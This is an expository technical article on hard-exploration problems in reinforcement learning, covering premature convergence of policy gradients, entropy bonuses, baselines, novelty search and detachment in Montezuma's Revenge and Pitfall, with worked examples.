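# Detachment, derailment and premature convergence in hard-exploration problems

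## Hard-exploration problems and how agents explore

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. A hard-exploration problem is a task whose rewards are so rare or misleading that ordinary trial and error seldom finds the good ones. On such tasks, an agent may settle for the first behaviour that earns a reward, or fail to return to places it had begun to search. Much of the research on these failures has used two Atari games from the 1980s, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, as test cases.

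### The learning problem

At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. An episode is one run of this exchange from a starting state to an end. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual Atari set-up in detail. In that set-up, an episode starts with a reset of the game and often ends when the player loses the last life, and the score is the plain sum of the rewards during the episode. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this rule.

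The agent's objective is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Machado and colleagues note that agents on Atari generally score better when they maximise the discounted sum of rewards, even though the final score is not discounted. However, discounting also means that a distant reward has little influence on the early actions that made it possible.

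Many algorithms learn an action value, q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate values could follow the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action.

Accurate values are hard to get because the agent produces its own training data. A supervised learner starts with examples and the right answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions influence the data it will see later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point central to the subject. Suppose an agent faces two doors and values both at zero. It happens to open the left door and finds one point, so the greedy policy always picks the left door from then on. Even if the right door hides a hundred points, the agent's estimate for it stays at zero because it never opens that door. An agent therefore has to divide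 its effort between exploitation (taking the action that looks best now) and exploration (taking other actions to find out what they are worth).

### Sparse and deceptive rewards

How much exploration a task requires depends on its rewards. A reward is sparse when the agent receives it only after a long sequence of correct actions. Until the agent completes that sequence once, every policy it tries earns no reward, so the rewards don't distinguish policies that nearly succeed from those that don't come close. Deceptive rewards are harder still. They give the agent feedback, but following it step by step leads away from the best solution to a local optimum, a behaviour that outperforms every small variation on it but falls well short of the best.

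Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, illustrate sparse and deceptive rewards with a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Rewards are sparse because there are few survivors. A penalty for damage to the robot seems sensible, but it can make the rewards deceptive, because an untrained robot is much more likely to damage itself than to find anybody. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a survivor earns 100 points and a damaging accident loses 1, and that an untrained robot finds a survivor once in a thousand trips and has an accident once in five. The average trip then earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points, while standing still earns zero. The robot learns not to search, although a skilled searcher would earn far more.

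Designers often try to fix sparse rewards by giving rewards more frequently, but this can make them deceptive. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward only on arrival is sparse, while a reward each time the robot reduces its straight-line distance to the machine is dense. The dense reward may steer the robot into a dead end that it can escape only by moving away from the machine for a while.

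The 2019 paper contends that most challenging real-world problems are of this kind, because people like to state goals in the abstract ("find survivors") and such goals give little guidance along the way. It supports this claim with examples, not a count. Atari games can be counted, and hard exploration is the exception among them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that simple random exploration is enough for a large proportion of the 60 games.

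### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

Both games belong to the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing learning agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games. In Montezuma's Revenge the player guides an explorer through an underground Aztec pyramid, past skulls, snakes, laser gates and vanishing floors, finding keys that open doors to further rooms. The first level has 24 rooms. The player must perform hundreds of precise actions between rewards, and mistakes carry harsh penalties. Bellemare and colleagues called it perhaps the hardest game on the platform. In 2016 most published agents averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the first level.

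Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 100 times in a row to reach a reward. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The odds are better in the real game because many different sequences of button presses lead to the same place, but they still shrink exponentially as the required sequence grows.

The game Pitfall has 255 jungle rooms but only 32 positive rewards. Many ordinary actions also bring small penalties, so its rewards are deceptive as well as sparse. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) report that agents learn a policy that effectively does nothing, either standing still or moving back and forth near the start. Many situations in the game also look almost identical on the screen but call for different actions.

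### Random perturbation

The oldest way to make an agent try actions other than the one with the highest estimated value is to add randomness to its choices. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the highest-valued action but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. With ε = 0.1, it does so on about one step in ten. Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature. When τ is close to zero, the agent is nearly greedy, and when τ is high, all actions are about equally likely.

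Other algorithms skip the conversion from values and train a stochastic policy directly, so that the agent explores simply by sampling from it. Training, however, raises the probability of whatever has paid so far. If one action's probability climbs close to 1, sampling no longer produces any variety. An entropy bonus works against this. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

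where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. It measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For four equally likely actions H is about 1.39 (with natural logarithms), and for one action at 97% and three at 1% each it is about 0.17. The algorithm adds a small multiple of H to the quantity it maximises, which makes it costly for the policy to concentrate on a single action without good reason. Bellemare and colleagues remark that A3C, a widely used algorithm of that time, needs such a term "to produce any sensible results".

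None of these methods accounts for where the agent has already been. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Boltzmann exploration explores equally widely in all states, including states the agent has seen a million times. Independent random moves also tend to cancel out. An agent that steps left or right at random along a corridor is typically about √n cells from its start after n steps, so it needs something like 10,000 steps to reach a door 100 cells away. This is tolerable in a game that gives points every few seconds, but close to useless in Montezuma's Revenge.

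### Intrinsic reward

A second layer of exploration changes the reward itself. The algorithm pays the agent a bonus, called an intrinsic reward, for reaching states that are new or surprising. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form as

r = e + βi,

where e is the reward from the environment (the extrinsic reward), i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of the bonus.

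The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. If the agent has visited it n times, the bonus is 1/√n, which is 1 for the first visit, a half for the fourth and a tenth for the hundredth. The bonus uses a square root because the margin of error of an estimate from n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus is large where the agent's knowledge is poor. Bellemare and colleagues trace the idea to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, whose bonus depends on how often the agent has taken a given action in a given state. That algorithm comes with a mathematical bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n cannot support this kind of guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

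Plain counting breaks down on video input, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice and nearly every count is zero. The contribution of Bellemare and colleagues was the pseudo-count, which generalises across similar screens. It relies on a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability on the basis of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on that screen once more. If the model behaved like a tally, with N earlier visits to this screen out of n in total, then ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

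N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A rise from 1% to 1.98% therefore corresponds to about one earlier visit, and a rise from 1% to 1.01% to about 99. The formula works even if no screen repeats exactly, provided the model assigns higher probability to a screen as similar ones recur. With a bonus of this kind, an agent learned within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

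Agents with intrinsic reward still take random actions, and Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) stress that the two have different roles. A bonus cannot attract the agent to a state it has never reached, so random actions must first find the new state, and the intrinsic reward then trains the policy to return there. The agent therefore keeps making random moves while it tries to repeat a long, exact path.

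### Sticky actions

Neither the Atari 2600 nor the original Arcade Learning Environment had a source of randomness. Every game began in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which stores the histories it has seen, replays the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, while the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the neural-network agent that had made Atari a popular benchmark, averaged 3,501. The Brute scored lower than DQN on three of the five games compared, but its successes were enough to cast doubt on what a high score meant.

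The remedy was sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the player's previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. Sticky actions thus greatly lower the scores of agents that rely on memorised sequences but have little effect on agents that respond to the screen.

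Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to the alternatives. Researchers commonly began each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, but everything after the start remained deterministic, and methods like the Brute still did well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but it can cause failures the agent can't prevent. In Q\*bert, for instance, one wrong jump carries the character off a pyramid. A sticky action only prolongs an action the agent chose, and the agent can cancel it by sending a new command. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) treat sticky actions as the community standard and exclude results obtained without them from their comparison with earlier work.

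### Scores without intrinsic reward

By the late 2010s, agents that explored only through random perturbation had made little progress on hard-exploration games. In a 2019 survey of earlier results, Ecoffet and colleagues found that methods without intrinsic reward, including DQN, A3C and the large distributed systems Ape-X and IMPALA, had scored at most 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human scores 4,753. None had completed the first level, though some had used as many as 22 billion frames, more than eleven years of play at 60 frames a second. On Pitfall, where the average human scores 6,463, none had scored above zero. The survey excluded agents that had learned from human demonstrations or had been tested in a fully deterministic environment.

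Planning did no better. UCT, an algorithm that looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge even though it could run its simulations in the game emulator. The emulator gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, but there were too many possible states for the search to find a reward.

These figures are historical. Agents with intrinsic reward surpassed them on Montezuma's Revenge but not on Pitfall, and in 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore, an algorithm that far exceeded earlier scores on both games. They hypothesized that the weakness of intrinsic-reward agents was largely due to two failures, detachment and derailment. Premature convergence is an older and more general problem.

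Premature convergence occurs when a policy settles on a locally rewarding behaviour before the agent has tried better ones enough. Detachment occurs when an algorithm loses track of a frontier (explored states that border on unexplored ones) before exploring it thoroughly. Derailment occurs when an agent fails to return to a state it already knows because its own exploratory actions take it off the path there.

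## Premature convergence: how an early reward traps a policy

A policy can settle on the worse of two options even when each takes a single step, so premature convergence does not require long paths or difficult mazes. The cause is the rule used to train the policy.

### Two routes

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. In the simplest case the policy is a softmax. It keeps one number θ(a) for each action a and turns these numbers into probabilities:

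π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If the algorithm knew the reward of every action, its update would be

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a) (r(a) − r̄).

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, r̄ is the policy's current average reward, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Researchers call this the exact gradient. The factor π(a) makes the number for a rarely chosen action change slowly, however good the action is.

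Suppose an agent starts every episode at a fork. Route A gives a reward of 1 and route B gives 10, but the agent found A first, and its policy now takes A 99% of the time. The average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. The exact update for B is 0.01 × (10 − 1.09) ≈ 0.089 times the learning rate, and the update for A is the negative of this. The average update therefore favours the better route. With a learning rate of 0.4, B becomes the more likely choice after 17 such updates.

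The agent doesn't know B's reward until it tries B, so it has to estimate the gradient from the routes it takes. In the simplest version of the method, an episode on A raises θ(A) by 0.01η and lowers θ(B) by 0.01η. An episode on B raises θ(B) by 9.9η and lowers θ(A) by 9.9η. The average change in θ(B) is still 0.99 × (−0.01η) + 0.01 × 9.9η ≈ 0.089η, but 99 updates in 100 lower θ(B), and only the rare episodes on B raise it. With a learning rate of 0.4, one episode on B would raise B's probability from 1% to about 97%.

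The outcome therefore depends on whether that episode happens in time. If B's probability stayed at 1%, 37% of runs would go 100 episodes without trying B (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But each reward of 1 lowers the probability slightly, to 0.56% after 100 episodes on A, which raises the share of such runs to 48%.

### Exact gradients: convergence that can take very long

Exact gradients remove this luck. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that with them the softmax update above always converges to the best action. For a single decision, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, the policy's average reward after t updates falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster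 than in proportion to 1/t.

The constant c matters a great deal in practice. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K actions, c is at least 1/K, but from other starting points it can be tiny. Mei and colleagues illustrated this with three actions whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

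The policy takes this detour because the update multiplies each action's advantage by its probability π(a). At the start nearly all the probability is on the worst action, so the average reward is only about 0.15 and both better actions gain. The second-best action gains more than four times as much as the best because it is more probable. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action has an advantage of only 0.1, multiplied by a very small probability. The policy is then on a plateau, where the gradient points toward the best action but is almost zero.

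The same work extends the guarantee to tasks with many states, provided that training episodes have some chance of starting in every state. Mei and colleagues called this condition "sufficient exploration" and constructed a task in which, without it, gradient ascent settles on a policy that is not optimal. The agent can't move between states in that task, and whether connected tasks also need the condition remained an open question. The condition removes most of the difficulty of hard-exploration problems, because an agent that regularly starts an episode one step from the reward doesn't have to find its way there.

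Even with the condition met, convergence can take impossibly long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a task with at most three actions per state on which the softmax method needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall across states down to 0.07, where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The conditions are otherwise favourable to the learner: exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and episodes that start in every state equally often. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor above 0.96, a learning rate below (1 − γ)²/5, and a number of states of at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶.

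The task is a chain in which the policy can learn the best action in each state only after learning it in states further along. The number of updates a state needs is at least roughly the number needed by the state two places earlier in this learning order, raised to the power 1.5. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the state learned two places later needs about 32,000, and the one four places later needs over five million. Li and colleagues designed the task as a worst case and left the constants unspecified, so the theorem gives no estimate for an ordinary task. It does show that exact gradients are not guaranteed to solve long tasks in reasonable time.

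Li and colleagues took the result as an argument for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to its effect on the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients, its convergence time does not grow with the number of states. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two of the most widely used algorithms, build on the same idea.

### Sampled gradients: commitment for good

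The ranking of the two methods reverses when the agent has to estimate the gradient from its own choices. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares them on a single decision with a unique best action and positive rewards that the agent observes without noise. Plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action. Natural policy gradient and a third method, which divides each gradient by its length, both have a positive probability of settling permanently on any given action. With exact gradients, these last two were the fast methods, and their shortfall shrank exponentially.

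The reason is the size of the step. In the natural method's sampled version, an episode adds ηr/π(a) to the number for the action taken and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-route example with a learning rate of 0.4, each episode on A adds at least 0.4 to θ(A), even when A's probability is already 99.99%. In the plain method, the step includes the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. The table gives the share of runs that have never tried route B, which starts with a probability of 1%.

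| Update rule (learning rate 0.4) | After 100 episodes | After 1,000 episodes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's probability fixed at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Plain policy gradient | 48% | 6% | 0% |
| Natural policy gradient | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Smaller steps make this failure less common. With a learning rate of 0.01, roughly 37% of runs with the natural method would never try B, but the policy would also take far longer to settle when it was right.

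Mei and colleagues (2021) turned this difference into a general criterion, the committal rate, which measures how quickly the probability of all other actions shrinks if the agent happens to choose the same action at every step. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. Plain policy gradient has a rate of 1. In the two-route example, B's probability after t episodes on A is about 1/(100 + 0.8t). The natural method has an infinite rate because the decline is exponential. Mei and colleagues proved that a method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if the rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Intuitively, a sum of terms like 1/t grows without limit, so the agent eventually tries something else, whereas a sum of exponentially shrinking terms is finite, so the agent may never do so.

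This safety limits how fast a method can converge. Mei and colleagues (2021) showed that a method certain to reach the best action can converge no faster than 1/t, and that a method with some probability of converging faster must also have some probability of missing the best action. The theorem covers methods for which repeatedly choosing the best action makes that action at least as probable as any other sequence of choices would, and for which the committal rate is the same for the best action and at least one worse action. In effect, the method has no advance information about which action is best.

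This offers an explanation for why the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. It also supports the usual remedy of running several copies and keeping the best. If 22% of runs fail, three independent runs all fail only about 1% of the time. In the two-route example, where 97% of runs fail, a 95% chance that at least one finds B would require about 100 runs. The theorem applies less directly to PPO and TRPO, which only approximate natural policy gradient and add safeguards of their own.

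### Baselines and forced sampling

Most practical algorithms subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before computing the update, usually to reduce noise. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline also affects which policy the algorithm ends up with.

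In their simplest case, one arm pays 1, the other pays 0, and the agent learns by natural policy gradient with a fixed step size and a fixed negative baseline. They proved that this agent has a positive probability of choosing the worthless arm forever. With a baseline of −1, a reward of 0 counts as 0 − (−1) = +1, so the update reinforces an action that paid nothing. They tested three step sizes with 100 runs of 200 steps each, and the share of runs that converged to the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this example, because every update then makes the better arm more likely to be chosen.

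Likewise, in the two-route example, a reward of 1 lowers B's probability only if the baseline is below 1. If the baseline is the average reward so far, which is exactly 1 until the agent tries B, the update is zero and B's probability stays at 1%. But algorithms usually have to learn the baseline during training, and if the estimate starts at zero and climbs slowly towards 1, the updates reinforce route A until it gets there.

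Choosing the baseline that gives the least noisy updates does not solve this. Chung and colleagues tested three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and compared two baselines at equal distances above and below the least noisy one, so that both gave equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, some runs ended on the arm with reward 0.7, while with the higher one, every run they plotted ended on the best arm. They proved that the least noisy baseline can lead to the wrong arm, whereas a noisier baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees the right one. A designer can't normally set such a baseline, since it requires knowing the rewards in advance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that a more practical baseline, the policy's own average reward in the current state, does let natural policy gradient with sampled updates reach the optimum, at a rate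 of 1/t. It works by making the updates less aggressive, while their variance remains unbounded.

Chung and colleagues also looked for the effect in a task with many steps. Their agent started in one corner room of a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The two neighbouring rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. With lower baselines, the policy lost its randomness sooner and tended to get stuck on inferior behaviour. With the lowest baseline, it settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned better returns but did not fully converge to the best policy. The experiment used exact action values, so poor value estimates could not have caused the failures.

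A more direct remedy is to separate the policy that gathers data from the policy being trained. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline if the data-gathering policy keeps choosing every arm often enough. The minimum probability of choosing each arm can be constant, such as 1%, or decline over time more slowly than 1/√t. The algorithm must also reweight the rewards to correct for the difference between the two policies. A 1% floor sacrifices little reward in a single decision, but if the better route requires 20 unusual actions in a row, a 1% floor on each action guarantees only one success in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

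### The limits of eventual convergence

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain sampled softmax policy gradient, with no additions, converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Earlier proofs had required very small learning rates. The theorem applies to a single repeated decision with a finite number of actions, noisy but bounded rewards, and no two actions with the same average reward. The proof relies on the factor 1 − π(a) described above, which slows commitment enough that the agent never repeats one action forever. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their preferences from features of the actions, under certain conditions on those features.

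The accompanying simulation shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence may be of little practical use. It used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran each learning rate ten times for a million steps. At rates of 1 and 10, all runs converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the optimum at the end, and at 1,000, three were. In these runs, the policy had put almost all its probability on a worse action. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit how long convergence can take.

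Later work measures the lost reward as regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the learning rate with two actions, proportional to the gap between their average rewards. Below it, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Above it, regret can grow as a power of that number on some problems. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that with more actions, a learning rate of the order of the square of the gap can already make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds on some problems with very many rounds, so the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate. In both cases, the safe learning rate depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions, and an agent that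 has barely tried one of them can't estimate it accurately.

### Deceptive rewards

In the two-route example, the average update points towards the better option, and the agent fails only because it samples too little. Under deceptive rewards, even the average update may point the wrong way. Pitfall is the standard example, and the update rule shows why agents there learn to do nothing. Suppose an untrained agent moves in half of its episodes and stays put in the other half, with an average reward of −1 for moving and 0 for staying. The overall average reward is −0.5, so the update for moving is 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.25 times the learning rate, and the update for staying is +0.25 times the learning rate.

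More data would not correct this estimate, because moving really is worse than standing still for an agent that cannot yet avoid the hazards. As the policy moves less, the agent also gathers less of the experience it would need to become good at moving. The convergence theorem for tasks with many states gives little assurance here, because it assumes that some episodes start within a few steps of the treasure, whereas a game of Pitfall always starts in the same place.

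The problem is not specific to gradients. Lehman and Stanley demonstrated it in 2011 with neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, and that improved by evolution: the program kept the better networks, altered them at random and tested them again. One version selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. In a maze where several dead ends came near the goal, this measure rewarded robots for driving into a dead end, and any robot on the longer, correct route scored worse for much of the way. The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal. It scored each network by how far its robot's final position lay from the positions that other robots had reached:

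novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, xᵢ),

where x is the final position and x₁ to x_k are its k nearest neighbours among the current robots and a stored set of earlier ones. Novelty search solved the deceptive maze far more reliably than the search for the goal. After a dead end had filled up with visits, it no longer earned anything, and only robots that went somewhere else scored well. The approach works best when there are few ways of being different, as in a walled maze. In a large open space a robot can go on finding new positions that have nothing to do with the goal.

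Conti and colleagues brought the idea to larger neural networks in 2018. They used evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a network, runs each for a whole episode, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. Altering the whole policy at once makes exploration more consistent than taking independent random actions. But when a simulated humanoid was rewarded for walking forward and a three-sided enclosure stood in its way, evolution strategies trained it to walk into the enclosure and stay there. Versions that also rewarded novel behaviour learned to go around. The comparison suggests that more coherent random variation is not enough when every small change to the current behaviour scores worse.

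Finding the reward is not always enough either, because whether it rescues the policy depends partly on how the algorithm learns from it. In 2019 Matheron and colleagues analysed deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks, a critic that estimates the value of each action and an actor that outputs a single action and shifts it in whichever direction the critic's estimate increases. They constructed a very simple one-dimensional task with a sparse reward and found runs that failed even though the agent had already come across the reward during exploration. If the actor's own behaviour does not lead to the reward, the critic learns that all actions near the actor's current choice are worth the same. The slope of the critic's estimate there is then zero, so the actor receives no signal to move, even though the rewarded action is in the stored data. In the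 two-route example, by contrast, one visit to B can be enough to turn the policy around.

### The entropy bonus

The usual remedy for premature convergence is an entropy bonus. In the two-route example, let τ be the weight of the bonus and p the probability of B. Each time the agent takes A, the reward of 1 lowers θ(B) by ηp, and the bonus raises it by ητp(1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 1%, the two cancel when τ is about 0.22. With a larger τ, B's probability recovers even before the agent has tried B.

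The protection is very sensitive to the weight τ. With τ = 0.1, the two forces balance only when B's probability is about 0.0045%, or one episode in 22,000. The required weight also scales with the rewards, so if A's reward were 10 instead of 1, τ would have to be ten times as large to keep B at 1%. A designer who doesn't know how large the local reward will be cannot easily choose τ in advance.

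The entropy bonus becomes a drawback at the end of training. Mei and colleagues (2020) showed that a fixed bonus changes the optimal policy from the one with the highest reward to the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, the same formula as Boltzmann exploration. With τ = 0.22 and rewards of 1 and 10, this makes no practical difference because the policy still takes B almost every time. If the rewards were 1 and 1.1, the same bonus would leave the agent choosing the better route only 61% of the time. Over a long task, the remaining randomness at every step can also keep an agent from returning to places it has already reached.

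The bonus shifts the optimum but speeds up learning. Mei and colleagues (2020) proved that, with exact gradients and a softmax policy, the shortfall from this altered optimum shrinks exponentially, compared with 1/t for the unaltered objective. For tasks with many states, the proof again requires that episodes can start in every state. They considered two ways of removing the bias. One is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switch it off. The proof for this method requires the gap between the best and second-best rewards, which the agent doesn't know, but they suggested switching instead when the policy has nearly stopped changing. The other is to shrink τ over time, for which they obtained only partial results.

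Like other random perturbations, the bonus does not account for what the agent doesn't know. For this reason, Mei and colleagues (2020) saw it as an aid to optimisation rather than a satisfactory answer to the exploration problem.

### Random rewards and retries

Recent work has looked for replacements that don't need an explicit bonus. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add random noise with an average of zero to the rewards and reduce it to a small or zero level during training. The noise keeps changing the rewards that the policy is trained to maximize, so the agent doesn't immediately settle into a repetitive routine when nearly all of the task's rewards are zero. They proved that the noise makes the agent's trajectories more varied, and reported that it improved PPO and soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on simulated robot control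 tasks with both sparse and dense rewards.

The method takes little compute because it needs no extra model to judge which states are new. But the proofs concern only variety, and greater variety doesn't guarantee reaching a distant reward. Because the noise averages out over repeated visits, it can't mark a particular region as worth further search, as a bonus based on visit counts can.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, observe that exploring makes sense only if the agent will get another chance, since an agent with one attempt should take the action it believes is best. They therefore score a policy by the best result it would achieve in M attempts, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the rewards, and call this objective ReMax.

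A small case shows how it changes the optimal behaviour. Suppose that with probability 75% only arm 1 pays, and with probability 25% only arm 0 does. With one attempt the best policy always chooses arm 1 and wins 75% of the time. With two attempts, a policy that chooses arm 1 with probability p scores

0.75 (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 (1 − p²).

The agent's chance of winning is highest at p = 0.75, where it wins about 81% of the time. Repeating the same arm gains nothing, so maximizing reward alone favors a policy that mixes arms. With three attempts, the best value of p falls to about 0.63.

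Unlike an entropy bonus, ReMax's objective depends on how much there is to discover. Nishimori and colleagues considered one arm that always pays 2 and another that pays 1 on average, through either modest, frequent payouts or large, rare ones. The best policy under an entropy bonus gives the second arm the same probability in every case, because only the average counts. Under ReMax with two attempts, the best policy never chooses the second arm if it can't pay more than 2. If that arm pays 10 with probability 10%, the best policy chooses it about 31% of the time.

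When the rewards are certain, the ReMax optimum is again to choose the best action every time, so the objective avoids the permanent bias of a fixed entropy bonus. However, the policy approaches that optimum more gradually. For two arms with rewards of 0 and 1, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of choosing the better arm and m is the number of attempts, generalised to any positive number. At p = 0.9, the slope of the score is 1 for m = 1 and only 0.2 for m = 2.

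In a task with many steps, an agent usually can't go back and retry from the same state. Nishimori and colleagues built a version of PPO that replaces the retries with queries to the critic, the network that estimates action values, and uses the critic's fluctuations during training as a stand-in for uncertainty. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it outperformed PPO with an entropy bonus and kept a higher policy entropy, with the best results at m between 1.2 and 1.4. On Craftax, a larger open-ended game environment, it was competitive with a carefully tuned entropy bonus. Objectives based on the best of several attempts have also been used to train language models, where policies can lose variety in a similar way.

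The substitution limits how much the method can help with hard exploration. A query to the critic returns only what the critic has learned, whereas a real second attempt could discover something new. If the critic has never received a reward from a distant route and its estimates there hardly vary, a larger m makes the policy commit more slowly but doesn't direct the agent towards that route.

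## Detachment: losing the way back to unexplored areas

Unlike entropy bonuses, random rewards and retries, intrinsic reward guides an agent toward places it has not explored, because the agent receives it for reaching new states. But the reward shrinks with every visit, so an agent that leaves an area half explored may later find too little reward along the old route to guide it back.

### Definition

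In the supplement to their paper, Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) define detachment as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". An area is interesting if evidence, such as a low number of visits, suggests that it could lead to undiscovered parts of the environment. An algorithm loses track of an area when it prematurely stops trying to go there.

They consider detachment almost inevitable for agents that maximise only the environment's reward, because such agents abandon little-explored areas for whichever area gives the most reward. In that case, detachment is a by-product of premature convergence. More surprisingly, they claim that agents with intrinsic reward also detach, even though that reward is meant to make them explore.

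### The two-maze example

Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) illustrate the mechanism with a hypothetical agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It happens to enter the West maze first, and the bonus leads it through about half of that maze. A random action then takes it into the East maze, which is also full of unvisited states, and it explores that maze completely. By then it no longer knows how to reach the unexplored half of the West maze, and it has already used up the bonus along the route back.

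Suppose a corridor of ten cells leads into the West maze. In each cell, one of four actions leads onward and the other three end the episode. An agent that has lost the way back and acts at random gets through on average once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tries.

With a bonus of 1/√n, the policy receives 1 on its first visit to each cell and learns to repeat the action that led there. If it learned each step perfectly from one success, it would make three wrong guesses on average before each of the ten right ones, so it would need about 31 tries to get through instead of a million.

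After 10,000 visits, each corridor cell gives a bonus of 0.01, and the whole corridor gives 0.1 in total instead of 10. Cells at the frontier inside the maze, with perhaps four visits each, still give 0.5. Suppose the agent now spends a long time in the East maze, until every cell there also gives 0.01.

An agent with a perfect memory would go back west, because with a discount factor of 0.99, the frontier's bonus makes the western route worth about 0.44 more than an equally long walk through the East maze. So detachment requires forgetting as well as a shrinking bonus.

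Neural networks use the same parameters for every state, so training on the East maze can overwrite what the network had learned about the West maze, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent then needs a million random tries again. The corridor's remaining bonus still points the right way, but the learning signal is a hundred times weaker than it was the first time, and small errors in the network's estimates can easily hide it.

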